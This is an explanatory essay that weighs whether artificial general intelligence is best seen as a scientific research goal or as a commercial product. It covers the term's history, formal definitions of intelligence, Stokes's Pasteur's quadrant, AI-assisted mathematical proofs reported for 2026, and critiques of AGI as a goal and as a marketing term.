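# General AI as a Research Goal and as a Commercial Product

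## What general AI means and where the two views of it come from

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks at about the human level or above. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, have made it their stated goal. The people who build, fund, test and regulate such systems disagree about how to define general AI and what it is for. On the research view, it is a scientific aim that should be judged by what people learn or achieve in pursuing it. On the product view, it is something companies make to sell and customers use, and it should be judged by its worth and its harm to customers and everyone else.

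A model is a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, together with the program that runs them. A product is what a company builds around a model so that people can use it, including an interface, tools, safeguards and usually a price. Lawyers and companies use the term general-purpose AI for existing models that people can put to many uses, without implying that those models match human beings. The models behind ChatGPT are clearly general-purpose AI, since they can write a poem or correct a spreadsheet, but people disagree about whether they are also general AI.

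Part of the dispute comes from confusing how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) could barely put a sentence together but were general. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind used this distinction to build a scale that classes systems as narrow or general and grades their performance from "emerging" to "superhuman". According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini counted as emerging AGI on that scale, meaning that they equaled or somewhat outperformed an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and her colleagues did not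 specify which tasks, or how many, a system must be able to do to count as general.

### One model on two days

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the model helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. She also reports that OpenAI says it can draft a tax return from a W-2, the form American employers use to record wages.

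Suppose a mathematician asks Astra to work on prime gaps. She wants to know whether its argument is new and correct, and perhaps how a system that learned from text found it. If the model fails, she has still learned something about it. Now suppose a subscriber gives the same model his W-2. He does not care how it works and wants only an accurate tax return for less than an accountant would charge. If the model fails, he may owe a penalty. Because the two users have different purposes, they also differ in how they judge success, what happens when the model makes an error, and who bears the consequences.

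### How the term travelled

Researchers were pursuing general AI before it had that name. In August 1955, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten men to test the conjecture that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these. The proposal mentions no customers or products, although two of the four proposers worked in industry. Claude Shannon was at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM, where he had helped design a computer already in wide use.

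Researchers made progress more easily on single tasks, such as playing chess, and most of the field turned to those. By the 1990s, the original ambition of building general AI had become slightly disreputable. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that "people thought you were a nutcase" for talking about real thinking machines. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov, those who still wanted general AI grew more frustrated, because the computer could only play chess.

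In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", a title he knew would cause a quarrel. He asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's account of the term gives 2007. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. Gubrud was already thinking about how such machines would be used, and was concerned with ones that could replace human brains in running a factory or planning a battle.

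Goertzel's circle used the term to describe their shared cause. According to web3.lu (2013), a personal website on the subject, he, Pei Wang and others were organising an Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute by 2006, fifty years after the Dartmouth summer. Scientific American reports two recollections of the term. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the coinage as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" that separated colleagues who did meaningful work from those who wasted their time on games. These recollections are compatible, since a term that unites one group can easily insult another. Bryson has a point, because some of that narrow work, including work on games, later helped the development of general systems.

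Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. *Artificial general intelligence or AGI a very short history* (2024) says he was "apparently" the key person who carried the ambition into the newer style of AI, which relies on neural networks, large amounts of data and graphics chips. It also says the newer researchers understood the term's marketing power well. This is a hostile reading of their motives, but it fits the fact that a term from a small research community soon appeared in the founding documents of companies.

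The most influential of those documents is OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This excludes systems that need constant direction, merely equal people, or excel in only a single trade. The definition covers only work that somebody would pay for. Earlier notions were broader. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* traces a narrowing from any task a human can do, including car repair, to tasks at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones among those.

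Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that this definition uses a value judgement where it should use a measurement. She told Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A system could therefore become AGI, or stop being AGI, because the labour market changed, even if the system did not. That is odd for a scientific category but less so for a forecast of economic effects, which may be closer to what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This drops the reference to money, but Johnson reasonably asks which humans it means, and what the systems must be smarter at.

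Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare academic and company definitions and find that researchers tend to stress learning and adaptation, while companies stress performance against people. Legg and Marcus Hutter, for instance, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Pei Wang defines it as the capacity to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. François Chollet, a former Google engineer, defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, arguing that a developer can achieve high performance on known tasks with enough data. A system that does most paid office work might therefore fail Chollet's definition if it had needed an enormous number of examples for each job. At the other extreme, Microsoft and OpenAI at one time defined general AI by a level of profit.

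The Charter definition does not make OpenAI's aim commercial, and a scientist could adopt it as a convenient external test for recognising AGI. The company also had no business plan in the spring of 2019, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked how it would make money and replied that "we have no idea". The AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024) opens with this exchange. By April 2026 products had become central. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that OpenAI wants "truly general AI" to reach as many people as it can, and that the company needs to build products to achieve this. The word AGI appears twice in *Our principles*, compared with twelve times in the Charter, which is shorter.

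### The claim about Astra

In September the company started using the term again. At the briefing for Astra's release, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Press reports differed on how much the company itself had claimed. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, while Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman spoke for himself. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this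 answer with some amusement and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

Altman had recently used nearly the same words, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while allowing that it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, replied that the term is relevant to a company that needs to reach AGI to keep raising funds. He was also confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

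Walsh was making a prediction and Brockman, in speaking of an "era", was giving an impression, so neither settles much. According to Information Age, Brockman cited Astra's speed with spreadsheets, forms and web pages and its high score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that compares AI systems with people on unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, saw meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Neither the speed nor the score shows whether Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as the Charter definition requires. Astra's performance is impressive, but whether it amounts to AGI depends on a definition that Brockman himself called a "gray, fuzzy thing".

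### Aims, systems and treatment

People arguing about Astra often mix up three questions: what the builders are aiming for, what kind of systems they have built, and how everyone else, from customers to courts, should treat those systems. Answering one does not settle the others, and thoughtful people combine the answers in unexpected ways.

Goertzel, a founder of the AGI research community, has an aim far removed from commerce. He has written that AGI is not just a matter of building tools for us, and he regards the human level as an arbitrary point on the way up. He has a modest opinion of Astra, the model OpenAI has put forward as possible AGI. He told Musser that it does nothing he could not do on his own and that it lacks a creative spark. He still uses it as a tool because it lets him get more done.

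Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because a machine that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks it was not trained for. His view does not imply that Google built the models for the sake of science, or that a general but clumsy system deserves special treatment. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that the label matters to anyone deciding what to use the systems for. Researchers can study how the models help or harm people without deciding whether to call them AGI. Science News suggests that a buyer may learn more from the cost per task than from a judgment about whether a system has general intelligence.

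Keeping the questions separate also shows where some common arguments go wrong. Walsh's remark about fundraising is a reason to distrust OpenAI's announcements, but it is not evidence about what Astra can do. Likewise, proof that Astra had matched every human ability would not show that its makers were doing science, or that a customer with a wrong tax return had no grounds for complaint. The separation also helps lawmakers. Pei Wang thinks it is impossible to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI, but the category of general-purpose AI lets lawmakers attach duties to a model with many uses without deciding whether it is intelligent.

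### Pasteur's quadrant

The builders' aims, at least, may still have to be of one kind or the other. Vannevar Bush, who directed American science during the Second World War, supported a similar view in his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. He wrote that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, and that applied research will drive out pure research if the two are mixed. Readers came to picture a line with pure science at one end and applied science at the other, so that moving towards use meant moving away from understanding.

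Donald Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur’s Quadrant*, argued that the line is a mistake. His chief witness was Louis Pasteur, who founded microbiology while working on spoiled wine and milk, diseased silkworms and rabies. Pasteur wanted to understand disease at the deepest level, which puts him at the pure end of the line, and every study of his maturity had a practical object, which puts him at the applied end. He cannot stand at both. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, therefore folds the line at its midpoint to make two axes, one for each motive, and gets a grid with four cells:

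| | Use is not a motive | Use is a motive |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding is a motive** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr on the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Understanding is not a motive** | No name, though Stokes notes that the cell "is not empty" | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison on electric light) |

Work towards general AI can fall in any of these cells, and a company that sells what it builds can work in the top right one. Stokes gives the industrial precedent of Irving Langmuir, who became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured. No scientist had seen such surfaces until the technology produced them. His explanation of their physics won him a Nobel Prize and laid the basis for patents that protected the company's market for years. Large language models, too, are manufactured things whose behaviour raises questions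 that nobody could have studied before somebody built them.

The grid shows that the two motives can coexist, but not that they will do so without conflict. Stokes sorts research by what inspires it and offers no rule for choosing between the motives when a deadline or a budget forces a choice. As he tells it, Edison allowed his staff no time to explore the deeper meaning of what they found while developing a commercial lamp. One night Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, saw a curious effect and noted it in his notebook, then went on with the lamp. Stokes suggests that if Edison had stopped to think about the effect, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron.

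## The case for seeing general AI as a research goal

People who see general AI as a research goal can defend that view in three ways. They can point to a question about intelligence that has nothing to do with use or price, to what the builders say they want and what they spend on it, or to the science that general systems now produce. These arguments reach different conclusions, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

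### A question without a customer

The first argument is that general AI can be a scientific aim even if nobody ever sells it. This follows if there is a well-defined question about intelligence in general and people can make progress on it by building general systems.

The best support for the first premise is a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled their definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments, from those that psychologists and other experts had given. They then put it into mathematics:

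Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The letter π stands for the agent, which may be a program or a person pressing buttons. Formally, the agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and what reward it will receive, given the same history. Examples of environments include chess and a game of guessing how two coins will land.

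V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1 and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments make up the set E, and Σ means adding up the results over all of them.

Since E is infinite, the environments cannot all have equal weight. Each is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a long random string has high complexity. The weight halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. The weighted sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

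Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a longer formula also fits all four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations will tend to do well in simple environments.

Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, which Legg and Hutter describe, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever it reverses its previous choice. The second is chess. A chess computer plays chess perfectly but can do nothing else, while a beginner soon works out the reversing game but usually loses at chess.

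| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess computer's reward | Beginner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.100** |

The beginner's score is 0.8 × 1/8 plus 0.1 × 1/1,024, about a hundred times the chess computer's. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very simple learning program.

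Legg and Hutter's calculation doesn't include wages, customers or prices, and it gives no special place to the human level. They even wonder whether people would score very highly, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. Their question is therefore scientific, but it differs from the question of whether a machine can match an office worker.

A well-known drawback of the formula is that nobody can compute K. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. But the second program might be only a few thousand bits long, and it would have printed a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print.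 (If the second program were longer than a million bits, one would raise the threshold.) This contradiction shows that the first program cannot exist. In practice, a researcher can find a short program for an environment but cannot in general rule out a shorter one, because some shorter candidates will still be running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop.

Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of randomness. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check it for many, and a tester could likewise try an agent in a finite sample of environments. This is a fair defence, since scientists often estimate quantities they cannot measure exactly.

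The choice of weights is a more serious problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition, and the toy case shows how much the scores depend on the weights. If chess took 3 bits and the reversing game 10, the chess computer would score 0.125 and the beginner about 0.013. Complexity also depends on which idealised computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable choice. However, those bits are in the exponent, so a shift of seven multiplies or divides a weight by 128. Somebody has to choose the computer, and that choice can change which player is rated more intelligent.

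The second premise is weaker than the first. Training a larger language model does not measure universal intelligence, and the company that trains it may learn little about why it succeeds. The first argument therefore shows that general AI can be a research goal, but not that anyone now building it is pursuing that goal.

### What the builders say and what they spend

The second argument is about the builders. Its first premise is that we learn people's aims from what they say and what they give up. Its second is that the builders say they are aiming for general AI and make sacrifices for it. The conclusion is that general AI is a research goal, at least for them.

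The case is convincing for the early researchers. Goertzel and his circle pursued general AI when colleagues thought it disreputable, and it is hard to see what they stood to gain except general AI itself. The case is harder to make for companies, because a declared aim of building general AI doesn't show what they want it for. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a major goal of the company's work as empowering scientists to advance research and technology for everyone's benefit. This aim is admirable, but it treats the system as an instrument for other people's science, much like a microscope.

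That announcement also shows how much computing this research can take. OpenAI used an unreleased model to settle a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, though no customer had ordered the proof. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own.

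Spending is evidence of an aim only if someone with a different aim would not have spent the money. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had heard rumours of two solved Millennium problems, had seen a jump in its internal model's performance, and wanted to evaluate the model on all the open ones. Such an evaluation is useful both to a scientist and to a company deciding what to release next, and both benefit from the publicity, so a company interested only in sales might well have paid for it.

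Scientific custom and commercial interest conflicted in OpenAI's dispute with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He had been working on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. In Willison's summary, OpenAI offered to wait until Buckmaster had published, or to let him write the paper on OpenAI's result, but would not invite Alpöge to be a co-author because he worked for Anthropic. By the usual custom of science, an author's employer has no bearing on whether he deserves credit. Yet OpenAI also offered to wait, which would have put it at a disadvantage in a race to be first. The company seems to have acted partly as a scientific group and partly as a competitor, though the account comes largely from Buckmaster's side.

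The argument is therefore sound for some individuals but inconclusive for the companies that employ them. A mathematician at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) may care only about the theorem, while the company pays for the computing because it hopes to sell a better model.

### The mathematics of 2026

The third argument is that general systems now make discoveries that scientists value. Whatever makes such discoveries is part of science, so building general AI is a research goal.

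The first premise is secure, at least for mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the run of results began in May, when an OpenAI language model resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, an internal OpenAI model answered a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The model proved that it can, by showing that the equations can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution stops being smooth, in a finite time. OpenAI then used its released model, GPT-6 Astra, to put the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

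In October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Williams gives the number as 706, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 from Quanta Magazine. Quanta also reports that most of the results came from a single prompt.

On 20 November Alpöge, working with an internal Anthropic model, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. Few people expected a proof so soon. Williams reports that expert forecasters had put the chance of any further Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

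The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge did not release an ordinary paper because, as Torres notes, the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers checked the code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they first made sure the formal statement was the right one, using a version that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people then compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

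The Riemann hypothesis is true, and an AI system did much of the work of proving it, but the third argument's other premise is weak. Telescopes also make discoveries possible, and a company may build them only to sell them. Astronomers who use a telescope learn about stars and very little about telescopes. In the same way, number theorists learn something about primes from the November proof, but the proof alone doesn't explain how a trained model came to find such an argument.

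It is not even clear how much mathematicians have learned so far. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish between a proof's logical validity, which a machine can check without understanding anything, and its intelligibility, which means that experts can grasp its ideas, connect them with what they know and use them again. People want both, and the two used to come together because nobody could construct an enormous valid proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. With AI, a proof can be valid without being intelligible. They conclude that OpenAI supplied an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that an answer becomes a solution only when people can understand it.

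Tao (2026), one of the best-known living mathematicians, had raised a similar worry five days before OpenAI's announcement. He pointed out that engineers and forecasters already model fluids well, so a proof about singularities would change little in practice. The problem was valuable because mathematicians expected to develop new methods while solving it. A solution generated mainly by AI might, in his word, "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. The objection is awkward for the research view, which judges the work by what people learn or achieve, because here they have achieved a great deal before learning much.

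The gap varies from one result to another. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three results from the same day by how well people had "digested" them. A readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first. Alpöge and Buckmaster's new Navier–Stokes proof, which was stronger than OpenAI's, came second because it had a clear strategy but still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Even a written version may help less than it seems to. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the computer-checked Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not correspond to the argument in the paper.

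This may be temporary. Mathematicians have only begun to study the Riemann proof, and Tao notes that they at least have a human author to ask about it. If they extract new methods from it, the complaint about intelligibility will be much weaker. Even then, the system will have been an excellent research tool rather than the object of the research.

A defender of the third argument can reply that the generality itself is the discovery about AI. Nobody knew that a system trained largely on text could do this, and building one was the only way to find out. The finding is real, but it concerns one kind of work. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to prove such theorems does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model might settle the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Legg and Hutter's formula gives reason for the same doubt, because success in one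 environment, however difficult, adds only that environment's weight to the total.

How much of the work the system did also matters. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whom Torres cites, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. Results from single prompts are better evidence of what a system can do unaided. To turn either kind of result into science about intelligence, researchers would need to know what the models had trained on, which problems they failed to solve, and how changing the training or the guidance affects the results. People outside the companies cannot run those experiments on an unreleased model.

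### Six traps

The most thorough criticism of the research view comes from researchers who want AI to be more scientific. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that general AI is a poor guide for the field in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They describe six "traps" that they think already existed and became worse once people began to talk about AGI.

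Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the first the illusion of consensus. Because everyone uses the same term, people assume that they share a goal and do not argue about what it should be. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to contested ideas as such, since privacy and fairness are contested too, and researchers who know this can argue about them productively.

The second, "supercharging bad science", most weakens the research view, because it concerns whether work towards general AI is science at all. A typical machine-learning paper presents a system and reports its accuracy on a benchmark. That may satisfy an engineer, because the system works, but a scientist would want to know which hypothesis the experiment tested, what result would have counted against it, and what else might explain the success. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers often present an engineering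 achievement as if it confirmed a theory. Researchers may also explore without a firm hypothesis and later present what they found as though they had set out to test it. Vague terms make both habits easier. A team that has not defined "imagination", for example, can cite many different outputs as evidence that its model has some.

The theorem from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run is as well tested as any claim in science, since a computer has checked each step of the proof. But as evidence about machine intelligence, the run looks like the kind of study that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise. The company tried its model on many famous problems, and success on one of them does not confirm any particular account of how the model reasons.

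The third trap is to presume that a goal is free of values when it is not, and universal intelligence is cited as an example. The criticism has some force, even though the formula does not include price. Someone must decide that achieving goals is what matters and that simple environments should count most, and those are judgements about which abilities are worth having. The formula is therefore only partly neutral, though it may still be useful.

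Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call it a "goal lottery" when luck or incentives decide what researchers pursue. Deep learning, the method behind today's models, was neglected for decades and then revived partly because suitable hardware happened to be available. They see the same danger in chasing the top score on a popular benchmark, which brings money and reputation even when the benchmark is a poor guide to how a system performs in use. They also count OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work, as an example.

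They use "generality debt" to mean treating a system's flexibility as a reason to put off decisions. A team that says its model can do anything does not have to say which tasks it is for, so nobody can test it under normal operating conditions. They list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from variety of tasks to variety of data, and complain that most papers leave the intended meaning unspecified.

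The last trap is to treat exclusion as normal. Advocates of general AI promise systems for everybody, but a small number of people set the goals. Users and affected communities have little say, and although psychologists have studied intelligence for generations, their debates are ignored. The cost of computing adds to the problem, since even leading universities have a fraction of the computing power that large companies can use. This gap is a practical objection to seeing general AI as a research goal, because science depends on other people being able to repeat the work.

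Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that some of the traps are faults of AI research in general. These faults would remain if everyone stopped using the term. Researchers chased benchmark scores long before general AI became respectable again. The paper gives a plausible explanation, supported by examples, of how the term makes these faults worse, but it does not measure how much worse.

### Whether the field needs a single goal

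Many researchers seem to share at least part of this scepticism. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers, 77% of whom prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

The figure is striking for a field whose richest companies have made AGI their stated goal, but it supports only limited conclusions. The survey covered a small part of a very large field, and its respondents may not resemble the much smaller group who train the most capable models. The question also contrasted two things that a person might want together. Someone could put safety first and still consider general AI a proper scientific aim, just as a medical researcher can put patients' safety first without giving up on a cure. Respondents answered before the mathematical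 results of 2026, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

Defenders of general AI as a shared goal accept that people have defined it badly and propose to define it better. The leading example is the scale in *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which grades performance and breadth separately. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one does as well as the top tenth. The scale therefore lets researchers ask how far a system has come instead of whether AGI has arrived. As Fletcher and Khan note, the paper also includes metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills, and calls for tests that resemble what people really do.

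This answers several of the objections. A team that reports a level has to say what it is claiming, and two teams that disagree can find out whether they disagree about performance or breadth. Because the tests must be realistic, researchers also have to decide which tasks matter to people, so usefulness is part of the research definition after all. Price is not the measure of usefulness, since Morris and her colleagues do not regard economic value as the only kind that matters.

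In discussing this reply, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree that Morris and colleagues reduce the illusion of consensus, and that a scale tied to specific risks, like the one engineers use for self-driving cars, could make hidden values explicit. They also concede that they cannot rule out an account of AGI that avoids all the traps. But they still give three reasons for dropping the goal.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' first objection to AGI as a goal is that people want it in order to unite the field, when the field needs many specific goals and many ways of reaching them. This is a good argument against having a single goal, but a much weaker one against general AI as one goal among others. Anyone who wants the field to have many goals should, to be consistent, let some researchers pursue general AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would reply that it does not remain one goal among others,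 because it takes most of the computing. That is an objection to how companies and funders divide resources, which they could change without abandoning the goal.

They argue next that no definition, however careful, can control what the words "intelligence" and "general" suggest to the public, and that interested parties will keep attaching hopes and fears to the term to win money or power. This seems right, and the way companies use "AGI" in their publicity supports it. Still, scientists have kept other words that the public misunderstands, and the remedy is usually to say exactly what they have measured.

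Finally, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have one overarching aim, it should be to support and benefit human beings. Few would object to that aim, but their own standard counts against it, because "benefit" is at least as vague as "general intelligence", people disagree about it because their values differ, and a company can claim it just as easily. They answer that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets its users' needs, and democratic ways to argue about what counts as a benefit. A researcher who adopted this aim would judge general AI by its effects on the people who use it.

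## The case for seeing general AI as a commercial product

Judging general AI by its effects on the people who use it is close to seeing it as a product, but people hold the product view for different reasons. Some argue that because companies sell the systems that exist and more than a billion people use AI, everyone should judge it as they judge other products. Others argue that "AGI" is a sales term presented as a scientific one. Lawyers and campaigners have a practical reason, since whoever makes a product may be held responsible for the harm it does.

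### From gods to products

*AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known description. They argued that the leading companies had misread their own success. People found many unexpected uses for ChatGPT, and its developers concluded that a model so general hardly needed a product built around it. OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app and eight to release an Android one. Google and Microsoft made the opposite mistake and pushed AI into everything, without asking which products it would improve. Narayanan and Kapoor thought OpenAI was by then becoming something like an ordinary product company, and they approved.

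They approved because they saw a wide gap between a model that can do a task and a product that customers can rely on. Closing that gap means solving problems of cost, reliability, privacy, security and interface design. Reliability shows the gap most clearly. A system that can book holidays will still fail as a travel agent if it gets the destination right only nine times in ten.

Cheaper computing narrows the gap for some tasks, because a developer can let the model try again. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. This helps only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. A proof checker can do that in mathematics, but a customer may not discover a mistake in their holiday arrangements until they reach the airport. The mathematical results of 2026 are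 therefore weak evidence about the quality of the products.

Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to general AI in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in May 2025. They contrast general AI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and affected the war almost at once. They argue that the arrival of general AI will be neither obvious nor quick to have effects. Its economic effects depend on firms developing applications, training staff and reorganising work, and on lawmakers adapting the rules. This took decades with electricity and computers. They defend that comparison at length in another essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and conclude from it that a company's announcement of AGI gives a business or a regulator no reason to change its plans.

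They also point out that OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which depends only partly on the AI and also on the world it is used in. If society does not let machines run experiments on patients, no machine can do the whole job of a medical researcher, however able it is. No laboratory test could then show that OpenAI had reached its goal, and people could recognise AGI only by looking back. Brockman's suggestion that people might one day look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI fits this view well.

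The events of 2026 support some of this position. By Brockman's own account, the "AGI era" had no effect on any contract. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that a shortage of new findings is not what holds science back, and mathematicians now have more proofs than they can digest. But AI gained a billion users within about four years of ChatGPT's launch, spreading much faster than electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly reply that opening a chatbot is easier than reorganising a hospital around one, but this makes the comparison with electricity less useful as a forecast. They concede that they could be wrong about AI that improves itself, which might speed up progress without limit. They want early warning systems for it, but deny that any definition of AGI would provide the warning.

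Part of the argument for describing general AI as a commercial product also weakens that description. If a wide gap separates a model from a product, then a model is not yet a product. The OpenAI model that settled the Navier–Stokes problem had no public interface, price or customers. Companies do not sell all the systems that exist, and the unsold ones include some of the most capable.

Still, companies do sell models with very little around them. They charge software developers by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Narayanan and Kapoor report that one OpenAI model cost $20 per million tokens and a more powerful successor cost 15 cents. A model sold this way is a product in the ordinary sense, just as flour is a product although most people want bread. The description therefore covers released models, including those that only developers buy, but not those that a company keeps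 to itself.

Even for a released model, a sale doesn't settle every question of how to judge it, since a mathematician and a taxpayer can want different things from Astra. Describing general AI as a product gives customers and regulators a standard, but it doesn't determine what researchers should be curious about.

### A word that sells

Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI is a poor milestone. Hanna and Bender (2025), a sociologist and a linguist, go much further in *The Myth of AGI*. They call the term a vague signifier for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and they argue that its definition varies mainly to suit the finances of whoever is trying to build AGI or the beliefs of a fringe movement.

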